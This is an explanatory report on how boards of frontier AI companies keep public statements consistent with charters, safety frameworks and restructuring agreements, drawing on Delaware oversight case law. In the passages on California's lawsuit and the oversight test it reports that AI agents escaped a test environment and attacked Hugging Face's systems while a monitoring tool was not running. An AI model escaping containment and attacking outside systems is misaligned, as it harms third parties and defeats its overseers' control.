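# How boards of AI companies oversee public statements and keep them consistent with governance documents

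## How frontier AI companies are governed and which documents bind them

A board of directors has final authority over a company. In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors. The directors hire the chief executive, and can dismiss them, and supervise the people who carry out the board's decisions. They also approve the largest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the founding documents. Management, meaning the chief executive and the staff below, trains the models, signs customers and writes nearly everything the company publishes. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, so directors can delegate the work but remain responsible for it. Most directors have other jobs, and they learn what the company is doing largely from the executives they supervise.

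The companies that build the most capable AI models often make public statements about their purpose, the safety of their models and who controls them. They also have governance documents, which are all the texts that set how a company must be run, whether or not they are legally binding. These range from the certificate of incorporation (the founding legal document of a Delaware corporation, often called its charter) to published safety policies. The board is responsible for keeping the company's public statements consistent with these documents, and how it does this depends first on the type of company it oversees.

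### Public benefit corporations, nonprofit parents and purpose trusts

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware's statute does not assign weights to these interests, so a board can favour the mission in one decision and the stockholders in the next and still comply. A company that calls itself a PBC has therefore promised less than many listeners will assume.

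A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty on the public's behalf. A nonprofit can control a for-profit company without owning most of its stock, as long as it has the right to choose the company's directors.

At Anthropic, trustees hold a special class of stock that carries the power to elect directors. Trustees have a duty to use the property they hold for someone else, usually named people. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a rarer kind of trust, the purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people.

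### OpenAI: one nonprofit, one company, nearly one board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In a restructuring completed on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the two share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

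The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate security, Class N common stock, although it was not the largest stockholder. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds Class N, and its board alone appoints the Group's directors. That memorandum and a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general make up the restructuring agreements, which set conditions on the new structure.

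The Foundation can also remove the Group's directors at any time. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal advocates critical of the restructuring, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that stockholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than one third of the board in any twelve months. Based on the closing figures, the other stockholders could reach two thirds without the Foundation if they all voted together.

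The Foundation's board now has eleven members. It had eight after the restructuring, including the chair, Bret Taylor, and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined the boards of both the Foundation and the Group in July 2026. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, also counts eleven members and lists only Christiano and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as sitting on the Foundation's board alone. Both attend the Group's board as non-voting observers. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to name a second Foundation-only director, and Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline.

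That leaves nine people who sit on both boards and owe a different duty on each. They serve the mission as Foundation directors but must balance it against stockholders' financial interests as Group directors. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance", which has some merit, since a parent board that never sees the business can hardly supervise it. Not For Private Gain describes a larger danger, that the Foundation's power to hire and fire the Group's directors will mean very little if the shared directors come to think mainly as directors of the company. The overlap also makes public statements harder to oversee, because most of the Foundation directors who might question a Group announcement have already had the chance to do so as Group directors.

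OpenAI addresses that problem mainly through the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board that can require safeguards or halt a model's release. Its chair, Kolter, cannot be a Group director. In addition, an unusual clause in the Group's certificate requires the Group's own directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. How far these provisions reach is uncertain. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security decision, and the contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public either.

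### Anthropic: a trust for the board, a founders' share for the rest

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The statement describes five classes of common stock, two of which determine who governs the company.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds Anthropic's Class T shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its certificate of incorporation at the close of its Series C funding round to create that class. The trust's power to elect directors then grew in steps, from one of five at first to a majority now. Trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed one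 empty seat and four serving trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; the national security specialist Richard Fontaine; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

Just before the offering closes, Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to a company that its seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. It has no claim on profits, and new stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public stockholders, and that the share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

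The trust therefore has a majority of the board, while the founders hold most of the votes on nearly all other matters. Public investors, who buy Class A stock, share the remaining 49.9%, and Anthropic warns them in the filing that they generally will not affect the outcome of any vote. Employees other than the founders will receive Class E stock, which carries voting rights on only a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

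Anthropic states in its filing that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes vacant seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists seven seats as of early October. Common stockholders fill two (held by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president), investors fill one (held by Yasmin Razavi), and the trust fills four. One of the trust's seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The statement "the trust elects a majority of the board" therefore matched the document, but trust-elected directors were only three of the six people on the board that month. By loops's reading of the certificate, the chief executive normally breaks a tie.

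OpenAI and Anthropic both use the label "Class N", but for different kinds of stock. At OpenAI, the Foundation controls the company through its Class N stock. Anthropic's Class N stock carries no vote except where the law requires one, and its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.

### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

No other large American developer has a comparable body above its board. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, classes Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, as a traditional for-profit corporation. DeepMind's website gives its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but Alphabet's directors have no duty to balance that mission against profit. Alphabet's founders hold about half the votes through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, holds a majority of its votes through the same kind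 of shares. xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, gave up that status the next year and is now part of SpaceX, so the directors responsible for its statements are those of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. Lévesque thinks the legal form matters less than it appears, because under financial pressure all these companies settle conflicts in favour of money. That may be right about behaviour, but the form still determines which promises an outsider can hold a company to, and Alphabet, Meta and xAI have fewer of them in binding documents.

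### The documents in order of legal force

The certificate of incorporation ranks above a company's other governing documents. The company files it with the state, it binds the directors, and any rule in a lower-ranking document that conflicts with it is void. OpenAI Group's certificate contains the mission and requires safety decisions to be based only on that mission.

Bylaws are the corporation's working rules, such as how the board calls a meeting, fills a vacancy or appoints officers. A listed company has to file its bylaws with the SEC, so anyone can read Alphabet's, but a private company does not have to publish its own.

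Agreements with regulators do not fit neatly into the order. OpenAI's memorandum with California cannot override the Group's certificate, but the state's attorney general is a party to it and can sue. The memorandum also shaped the certificate, because the attorneys general made the mission-only rule a condition of not objecting. Delaware's attorney general will receive advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

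Governance guidelines are policies a board adopts for its own conduct, such as who counts as an independent director and how to handle conflicts of interest. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to maintain them. In most companies, these guidelines are among the easiest rules to change.

Safety frameworks, the published policies on how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them, were purely voluntary until California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53. OpenAI now has two. The current version of its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI wrote the second, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, so breaking it can bring penalties. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the newer one weaker. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside parties to evaluate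 models and stress-test safeguards, while under the Frontier Governance Framework OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one largely covers models it releases. OpenAI's fuller commitments are therefore in the document with less legal force. Critics allege that OpenAI has also failed to meet enforceable commitments. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control.

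Published principles have no legal force of their own. The best-known example is the 2018 OpenAI Charter, which despite its name is a policy document and not the company's certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, but as Not For Private Gain notes, the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally, and it is not. OpenAI (2026) set out five further principles in its public policy agenda, beginning with "Democratization".

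Blog posts and interviews are the least binding. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The post did not commit OpenAI to anything, but it was a public statement by a sitting director, and it was rather different from the Foundation's announcement of the appointment, published the same day.

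The power to amend follows roughly the same order, with exceptions where a stronger document protects a weaker one.

| Document | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | OpenAI Group's certificate | The board and the stockholders together. The Foundation must also approve in writing a new mission or a change that harms its Class N rights |
| Bylaws | Alphabet's bylaws | Stockholders, and the board as well if the certificate allows it |
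| Agreement with a regulator | OpenAI's memorandum with California | Both parties, by agreement |
| Governance guidelines | OpenAI Group's guidelines | The board, but at OpenAI only with the Foundation's written approval |
| Safety framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The company, which under SB 53 must publish a material change and its reasons |
| Published principles | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI, though dropping the Charter could breach the restructuring agreements |
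| Blog post or interview | Christiano's personal statement | Its author |

### Where statements and documents come apart

A board has to watch what its company says about its mission, the safety of its models and its corporate structure. OpenAI has had trouble with all three kinds of statement.

The Charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty of loyalty and care to the organisation they serve. The sentence is close to the truth for the Foundation's directors. The Group has also adopted the Charter as its own, although the sentence is true of its directors only on safety and security. On pricing, lobbying or a stock-market listing, they must also weigh the stockholders' interests.

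California's attorney general has sued both the Foundation and the Group over safety. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI may rebut these allegations. The state sued under a law against unfair business practices, which does not require a breach of the certificate, so even an assurance near the bottom of the table can end up in court.

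When Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, took the company to trial in 2026, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor testified that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This was a fair answer about research staff, but as a description of OpenAI it left out the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain took it as a sign of how the company regards its nonprofit parent.

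Gaps between a company's public statements and its governance documents can harm several groups. Donors gave money to a charity for a stated purpose and have no stake to sell if that purpose changes. Employees choose where to work partly because of the mission, and those who run dangerous tests need to know whether the press release or the internal policy contains the binding rule. Users mostly cannot inspect a model, so they have little to rely on besides the company's word. Investors need to know when directors may lawfully put profit second, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing blurs this by claiming a great mission while trying to sound like a normal company.

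Regulators may have relied on company statements more directly than anyone else. California's memorandum formally defines what OpenAI told the state about its future structure as "Representations", and the attorney general agreed not to object on the understanding that OpenAI would carry them out.

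## What directors must do by law about the company's public statements

Under Delaware law, directors' responsibility for their company's public statements comes from two general fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they make a decision. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation. Loyalty includes a duty of oversight, under which directors must set up a system that reports serious problems to them and must act on its warnings. The law does not require them to approve, or even read, most of what the company publishes. If the company publishes a false claim about its product's safety, a court will mostly consider what the directors knew and how they had arranged to find out.

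### The two tests

Lawyers call a suit over failed oversight a Caremark claim, after a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors to refer patients to it. The company pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million. Its stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate disputes, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But the judge, William Allen, wrote that a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight could make directors personally liable.

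Ten years later, in Stone v. Ritter, the Delaware Supreme Court turned Allen's remarks into two tests. Directors fail the first if they never set up a reporting system, and the second if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it. Either failure requires bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because the bank had a compliance programme that reported to the board.

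The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first test harder to pass for risks central to a company's business. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. It recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workers. Managers reported to the board on general operations but, according to JD Supra, decided for themselves whether those reports covered food safety. The court held that leaving this to managers' discretion was not enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical", and let the suit go ahead. Blue Bell was privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes, so an AI company's directors owe this duty long before the company goes public.

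In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, which requires them to watch for problems within their own area and report them upward. McDonald's stockholders had alleged that the company's head of human resources ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. A few weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings. By the same reasoning, if an AI company's head of safety is an officer, they would have to tell the board when test results contradict a published safety claim.

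### Clovis: the board saw one number and the public another

Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market, and its prospects depended largely on rociletinib, a lung cancer treatment competing with AstraZeneca's Tagrisso. It had adopted a standard trial protocol that measured success mainly by the share of patients whose tumours shrank. According to the stockholders who sued, the protocol counted a patient only after a second scan confirmed the result. Clovis published rates of about 60% that combined confirmed and unconfirmed results. *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019) describes what the directors had allegedly seen in the meantime.

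| What the board saw | What Clovis published next |
|---|---|
| June 2014: a 58% rate that managers expected to improve after second and third scans | August 2014: a press release repeating 58% |
| Autumn 2014: a slide marking the rate "Unconfirmed" | November 2014: a press release giving 67% |
| December 2014: a forecast of under 60%, possibly under 50%, by mid-March | February 2015: an annual report, signed by the directors, repeating the inflated rates |
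| April 2015: slides showing 53.3% in the best group of patients and 37.1% in the worst | The next day: a medical journal article giving 59% |
| October 2015: a slide giving 46%, labelled as a mix of confirmed and unconfirmed results | November 2015: a press release citing 60% |

In July 2015 the whole board also signed a prospectus that gave the rate as 60%, and Clovis raised more than $316 million. That November the company published the confirmed rate, which was as low as 28 to 34%, and its share price immediately dropped 70%.

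Clovis's directors passed the first test because a board committee was responsible for compliance with drug regulations and the board discussed the trial at every meeting. Slights let the case proceed on the second test because the directors had allegedly watched the company misreport its most important number and done nothing. The directors argued that the point was highly technical and that the regulator had accepted unconfirmed results at the interim stage. Slights replied that they were experts who had relied on the same number to raise money, and that the slides should at least have prompted them to ask questions. The ruling only allowed the claim to continue, and Slights warned the stockholders that the drug may not have worked, in which case better oversight would not have saved their investment. In related cases, Clovis paid a $20 million civil penalty to settle with the SEC, and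 a securities class action settled for $142 million.

The parallel with AI is fairly close. A safety evaluation result, like a tumour response rate, means little unless readers know the rules used to produce it, and a press release can easily omit a word such as "preliminary" that appeared in the board's slides. Directors who had seen both would find it hard to claim they did not know about the difference.

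### Boeing: directors' claims about their own oversight

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn held that the stockholders had adequately alleged failures under both tests. None of the board's five committees had airplane safety in its charter. The audit committee handled risk in general, but according to the complaint it never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX, from the plane's development to its grounding. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

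The directors' own public statements made the case against them worse. In 2019 David Calhoun, then the lead director, told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. The board's records, as the stockholders presented them, contained no evidence of either. Zurn inferred from these claims that the directors knew what proper oversight would have involved and knew they had not done it, which helped to establish bad faith. The directors disagreed, writing in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification* that they remained confident of their position once the court had the full record, including Calhoun's complete transcripts.

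The court never decided that point because the parties settled in November 2021. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, recruit directors with relevant expertise and separate the roles of chair and chief executive.

Stockholders sued again after a panel that was missing its bolts blew off a Boeing jet in January 2024, but this time they lost. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, found that the board had discussed safety at every meeting and that the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The stockholders presented 95 pages of routine board reports as ignored warnings. Zurn held that a report counts as a red flag only if it shows that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and only if it concerns the problem that later caused the damage. Zurn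 did not count even a 2023 report that efforts to stop workers from wrongly certifying manufacturing steps had not yet produced "meaningful improvement", since managers were still working on the problem.

Zurn also separated business risk from legal risk. Directors have wide discretion over how fast to build planes and how much risk to accept, but they may not knowingly break the law. At an AI company, directors' discretion over a false safety claim therefore depends largely on whether the claim is illegal or only bad business.

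### Malone v. Brincat: directors who knowingly mislead

The plaintiffs in Clovis and Boeing complained mainly of what directors had failed to do, but in Malone v. Brincat (1998) stockholders accused directors of spreading false information themselves. They alleged that the directors of Mercury Finance, a lender, had knowingly overstated its earnings over several years, and that the company lost nearly all its value, about $2 billion, as a result. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the directors had not asked stockholders to vote or take any other action.

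The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and held that directors who knowingly spread false information that harms the corporation or a stockholder breach their fiduciary duty, even if they are not asking for a vote. It upheld the dismissal because the complaint did not properly state a claim for either kind of harm, but it let the plaintiffs try again. The rule covers public communications as well as letters to stockholders, so a blog post about a model could in principle fall under it. Its main limit is that the director must know the information is false, so a director who carelessly repeats a false claim has not broken it. Federal securities law, which investors use far more often, has its own standards.

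### How the duty changes in a public benefit corporation or a nonprofit

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe the same duty of oversight as other Delaware directors, but they may weigh different interests when they make a decision. Section 365 of title 8 of the Delaware Code sets out the balance between stockholders, people affected by the company and the public benefit, and it protects directors who strike it. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. Directors owe no duty to the people affected by the company, or to anyone with an interest in its public benefit, merely because the company is a PBC, so the section gives the public no claim against them. Not For Private Gain pressed this point with the attorneys general before OpenAI restructured, and argued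 that a PBC's directors would not have to put the mission first unless the certificate changed the default.

This gives directors considerable freedom over how much to publish. A board that studies a safety problem and decides, for commercial reasons, to publish only what the law requires has probably complied with section 365. The protection covers only informed decisions, so a board that never looked at the problem is in a weaker position. Directors also may not publish something they know to be false, however they balance the interests involved. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, including the objectives the board has set and facts about whether the company met them.

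A nonprofit's directors have no stockholders' interests to weigh. In Oberly v. Kirby (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court applied ordinary corporate standards to the directors of a charitable corporation, but said they also have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". They could not defend a misleading safety claim by arguing that it helped sales.

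Most of OpenAI's directors sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the Group. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on the difference between the two roles from the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. This may help them remember which interests to weigh in each role. But a director who learns at a Group meeting that a published claim is false also knows it as a Foundation director, and would struggle to justify it if the Foundation's board did nothing.

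### Does OpenAI's mission-only clause cover public statements?

OpenAI Group's certificate departs from section 365 on one subject, safety and security. Under the California memorandum, the Group's directors must consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The version in Delaware News (2025), which announced that state's conditions, is slightly wider because it adds "and its technology". Neither version mentions public statements.

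There is a good case that the clause covers them. "Related to" is broad, and the memorandum's examples follow the word "including", so the list is not complete. One example is "all actions and decisions" of the members of the Safety and Security Committee. Suppose the committee approves a model on condition that OpenAI warns users about a known weakness. The wording of that warning is then part of the safety decision, since a vague warning would defeat its purpose. The clause is also meant to keep profit out of decisions where it could endanger people, and a company that sells a model has a financial reason to describe it as safer than it is.

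The narrower reading is based on the committee's job, which the memorandum describes as overseeing safety "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. On this view, a press release describes those practices but is not one of them. Not For Private Gain favors a broader clause and notes that this one does not explicitly cover lobbying, which consists largely of statements, many of them about risk. A very wide reading would also be odd, because directors would have to ignore stockholders' interests when approving any advertisement that contained the word "safe", or a prospectus, whose purpose is to inform investors.

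The wider reading seems stronger for factual claims about a particular model or incident, and the narrower reading for general advocacy. Outsiders cannot determine which reading applies until OpenAI publishes its interpretation or the committee's contract.

The answer matters more for silence than for false statements, which directors may not knowingly approve under either rule. If an OpenAI model behaved dangerously in a test and no law required the company to disclose it, section 365 would let the Group's directors consider the sales they might lose by publishing, but the mission-only clause would not. Under that clause, they might still keep quiet for safety reasons, for example because the details would help attackers, but they should be able to show that this was the actual reason.

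### An invented board that never asked

Suppose a Delaware company has one product, an AI model. The company promises on its website that outside experts test every version for its ability to assist cyberattacks before release. The directors have read this promise but never asked to see a test report. To meet launch dates, the staff skipped the tests on two versions. Criminals then used one of those versions to break into hospital systems, and the company lost its largest customers and paid a penalty to a regulator. A stockholder wants to sue the directors on the company's behalf.

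The decision to sue normally belongs to the board, so a stockholder would first have to show, with specific facts, that too many directors cannot judge the claim fairly because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Those facts usually have to come from the company's internal records.

Next, the stockholder would have to tie the false promise to a legal obligation at the centre of the business. If the company has only one product, the stockholder can easily show that the product's safety is important. A legal obligation used to be harder to show, but California's SB 53 now forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they comply with their own safety frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company's framework also promised the outside tests, the claim on its website became a matter of legal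 compliance. Without such a rule, a court might treat the skipped tests as a business risk and defer to the directors.

For the first test, the stockholder would look for a committee responsible for safety, a schedule of reports, and minutes that record a discussion, all of which Boeing's board lacked before 2019. Directors who failed to ask for evidence could still have had a system. If managers had to send the board a safety report every quarter, the directors would probably pass, even if the reports were thin and nobody questioned them. If managers reported only when they chose to, the case would look much more like Blue Bell's.

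To meet the second test, the stockholder would need to show that a warning reached the board, such as an email from an engineer about the skipped tests or a slide with an empty column where the results should be. The directors didn't ask about the tests and received no warning, so they cannot have ignored one. Their failure to ask counts against them under the first test, so the stockholder would do better to concentrate on that one. A claim under Malone would fail because the directors did not know the statement was false.

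Bad faith is the hardest part to prove. The stockholder would have to persuade the court that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely lazy or too trusting. A public statement about the board could provide the deciding evidence. If the company had also announced that its directors "review all safety testing", the minutes would contradict that claim, much as Boeing's records contradicted Calhoun.

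Finally, the stockholder would have to connect the failure to the company's losses. The directors would reply, as Slights suggested Clovis's directors might, that the outcome would have been the same because the tests might not have caught the problem. The stockholder could trace the regulator's penalty for the false statement to the directors more easily than the loss of customers.

Such a claim over OpenAI's conduct in 2026 would probably fail the first test. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested delays to model releases, which is good evidence of a working system. The result under the second test is less certain. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cyber evaluation on June 27, more than three weeks before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging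 Face, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring the AI systems it uses internally, yet one of its main monitoring tools did not run on the evaluations involved. A plaintiff would need to prove that someone told the committee about these problems, and whether anyone did is not public. California's suit over the same events does not depend on what the committee was told, because the state need not prove bad faith by any director.

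### How much the threat of a lawsuit achieves

Many lawyers would say that directors have little to fear from these duties. Allen himself called the Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Most Delaware companies also have a clause in their certificate, as section 102(b)(7) permits, that protects directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, so even gross carelessness with a press release will usually cost them nothing. Section 365 also protects directors of PBCs. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests properly is not treated, for the purposes of such a clause, as having acted in bad faith or disloyally. When directors do settle, their insurers often pay.

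Bad faith, however, falls outside the protection, and suits about a company's central risk have survived motions to dismiss at Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing. After that, plaintiffs can demand emails and question directors under oath, which gives defendants strong reasons to settle. Besides the insurers' payment, the Boeing settlement changed how the board worked.

Directors face a real threat of liability if the board has no system for overseeing the company's most important risk, but the threat shrinks quickly once it has one. The second Boeing ruling shows that directors can receive a lot of disappointing news without becoming liable, as long as managers are visibly working on the problem. The duty of oversight therefore gives a board reason to set up a committee and read its reports. It does much less to make the company's statements accurate, because directors can fully meet the duty and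 still believe, in good faith, a safety claim that turns out to be wrong.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. This would help most at companies with nothing in place, and courts would no longer have to decide whether a reporting system existed. But Boeing's record suggests that a committee isn't always enough. By 2022 Boeing had a safety committee of well-qualified, independent directors, yet a jet left its factory the next year with bolts missing.

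## Recording existing promises and deciding who approves new statements

A committee can compare a new statement with the company's promises only if someone has collected those promises in one place. They are usually scattered across certificates, settlements, policies, tax returns and years of blog posts, written by different people for different readers. A promise register lists each of a company's public commitments with its source, legal force, owner and evidence.

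### Building a promise register

Whoever compiles the register should start with binding documents and work down to what executives have said in interviews and under oath. Companies easily forget pledges they signed alongside others. Anthropic, for example, relates its safety practices to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and two other pledges.

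Each entry should contain a single promise in its exact words, with the date and a saved copy of the page. Paraphrasing is risky because the verb often determines how much the company has promised. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company "will" publish evaluation results for major releases, but only that it "expect[s]" to update the framework before any model reaches the most dangerous level. A summary that turned both into firm commitments would make OpenAI look stricter than it was, and the company might later appear to have broken a firm promise it had not made.

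Legal force belongs to the promise and not to the document, since one promise can appear in several places. Four grades are probably enough.

| Grade | Who can act if the company breaks the promise | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | An attorney general, a stockholder or the other party to an agreement | The Group may not change its mission without the Foundation's written approval |
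| Backed by a statute | A regulator, which can seek penalties | OpenAI will publish its reasons for a material change to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days |
| Public only | Nobody can enforce the promise itself, though a false account of it may be deceptive | OpenAI will halt development of certain models until it has specified safeguards |
| Expectation | Nobody | OpenAI expects to update the Preparedness Framework before it has such a model |

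The owner of a promise should be the person who can keep it, which usually rules out the communications staff who drafted it. Each entry needs to name that person, a deputy, and the committee they report to, because a job title isn't enough. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness are among the people who may propose changes to it. The head of safety systems announced their departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, as Not For Private Gain notes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders could not tell that summer who was responsible for the framework's promises, but a director should be able to look it up.

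The evidence column should name the record that would show whether the company has kept the promise, and who last checked it. Not For Private Gain has compiled something like this register from outside the company. In September 2026 it reviewed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements and rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", often because there was no public evidence for or against compliance. A board can check more thoroughly because it can request internal records, such as an attendance list showing whether OpenAI's shared directors had taken their annual training.

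Owners should confirm their entries every quarter, and the committee should read any changes. A new model, a serious incident, a restructuring or the owner's departure should prompt an immediate review. OpenAI's restructuring apparently did not prompt one. Not For Private Gain points out that nearly a year later, the Preparedness Framework still did not account for the split between the Foundation and the Group, or for the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release.

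The closest thing to a published register is Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page where Anthropic describes its practices by topic and lists the related pledges under each. A promise with no corresponding practice would therefore not appear. Some of the page is also out of date. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint a majority of directors "over time", although the trust now has that power.

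A company's lawyers may object that a list of unmet promises would help anyone who sues. It would if directors read an entry and did nothing, because the entry would then be evidence that they ignored a warning, which most plaintiffs struggle to find. Directors can avoid this by acting on the entry. Going without a list may not protect them either, since Blue Bell's directors were sued even though they did not know about the problem.

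### A worked entry: did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

American charities describe their mission in a public tax return, Form 990. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) compared the descriptions in all nine of OpenAI's returns and reported that the company had eventually dropped the word "safely".

| Tax year | Mission in the return | Words about safety |
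|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity | Help the world build "safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same, plus "safely" |
| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | None |

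Gioino writes that every OpenAI return before the 2024 one contained "safely", but the article quotes that word only from the 2022 and 2023 returns. Before that, OpenAI used "safe". The 2024 return, which came out in November 2025, contains neither word.

However, the mission wording in that return had already appeared in the 2018 OpenAI Charter. In the Charter's next sentence, OpenAI said it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework opens with the mission, the Group's certificate contains it, and the restructuring did not change the Foundation's mission.

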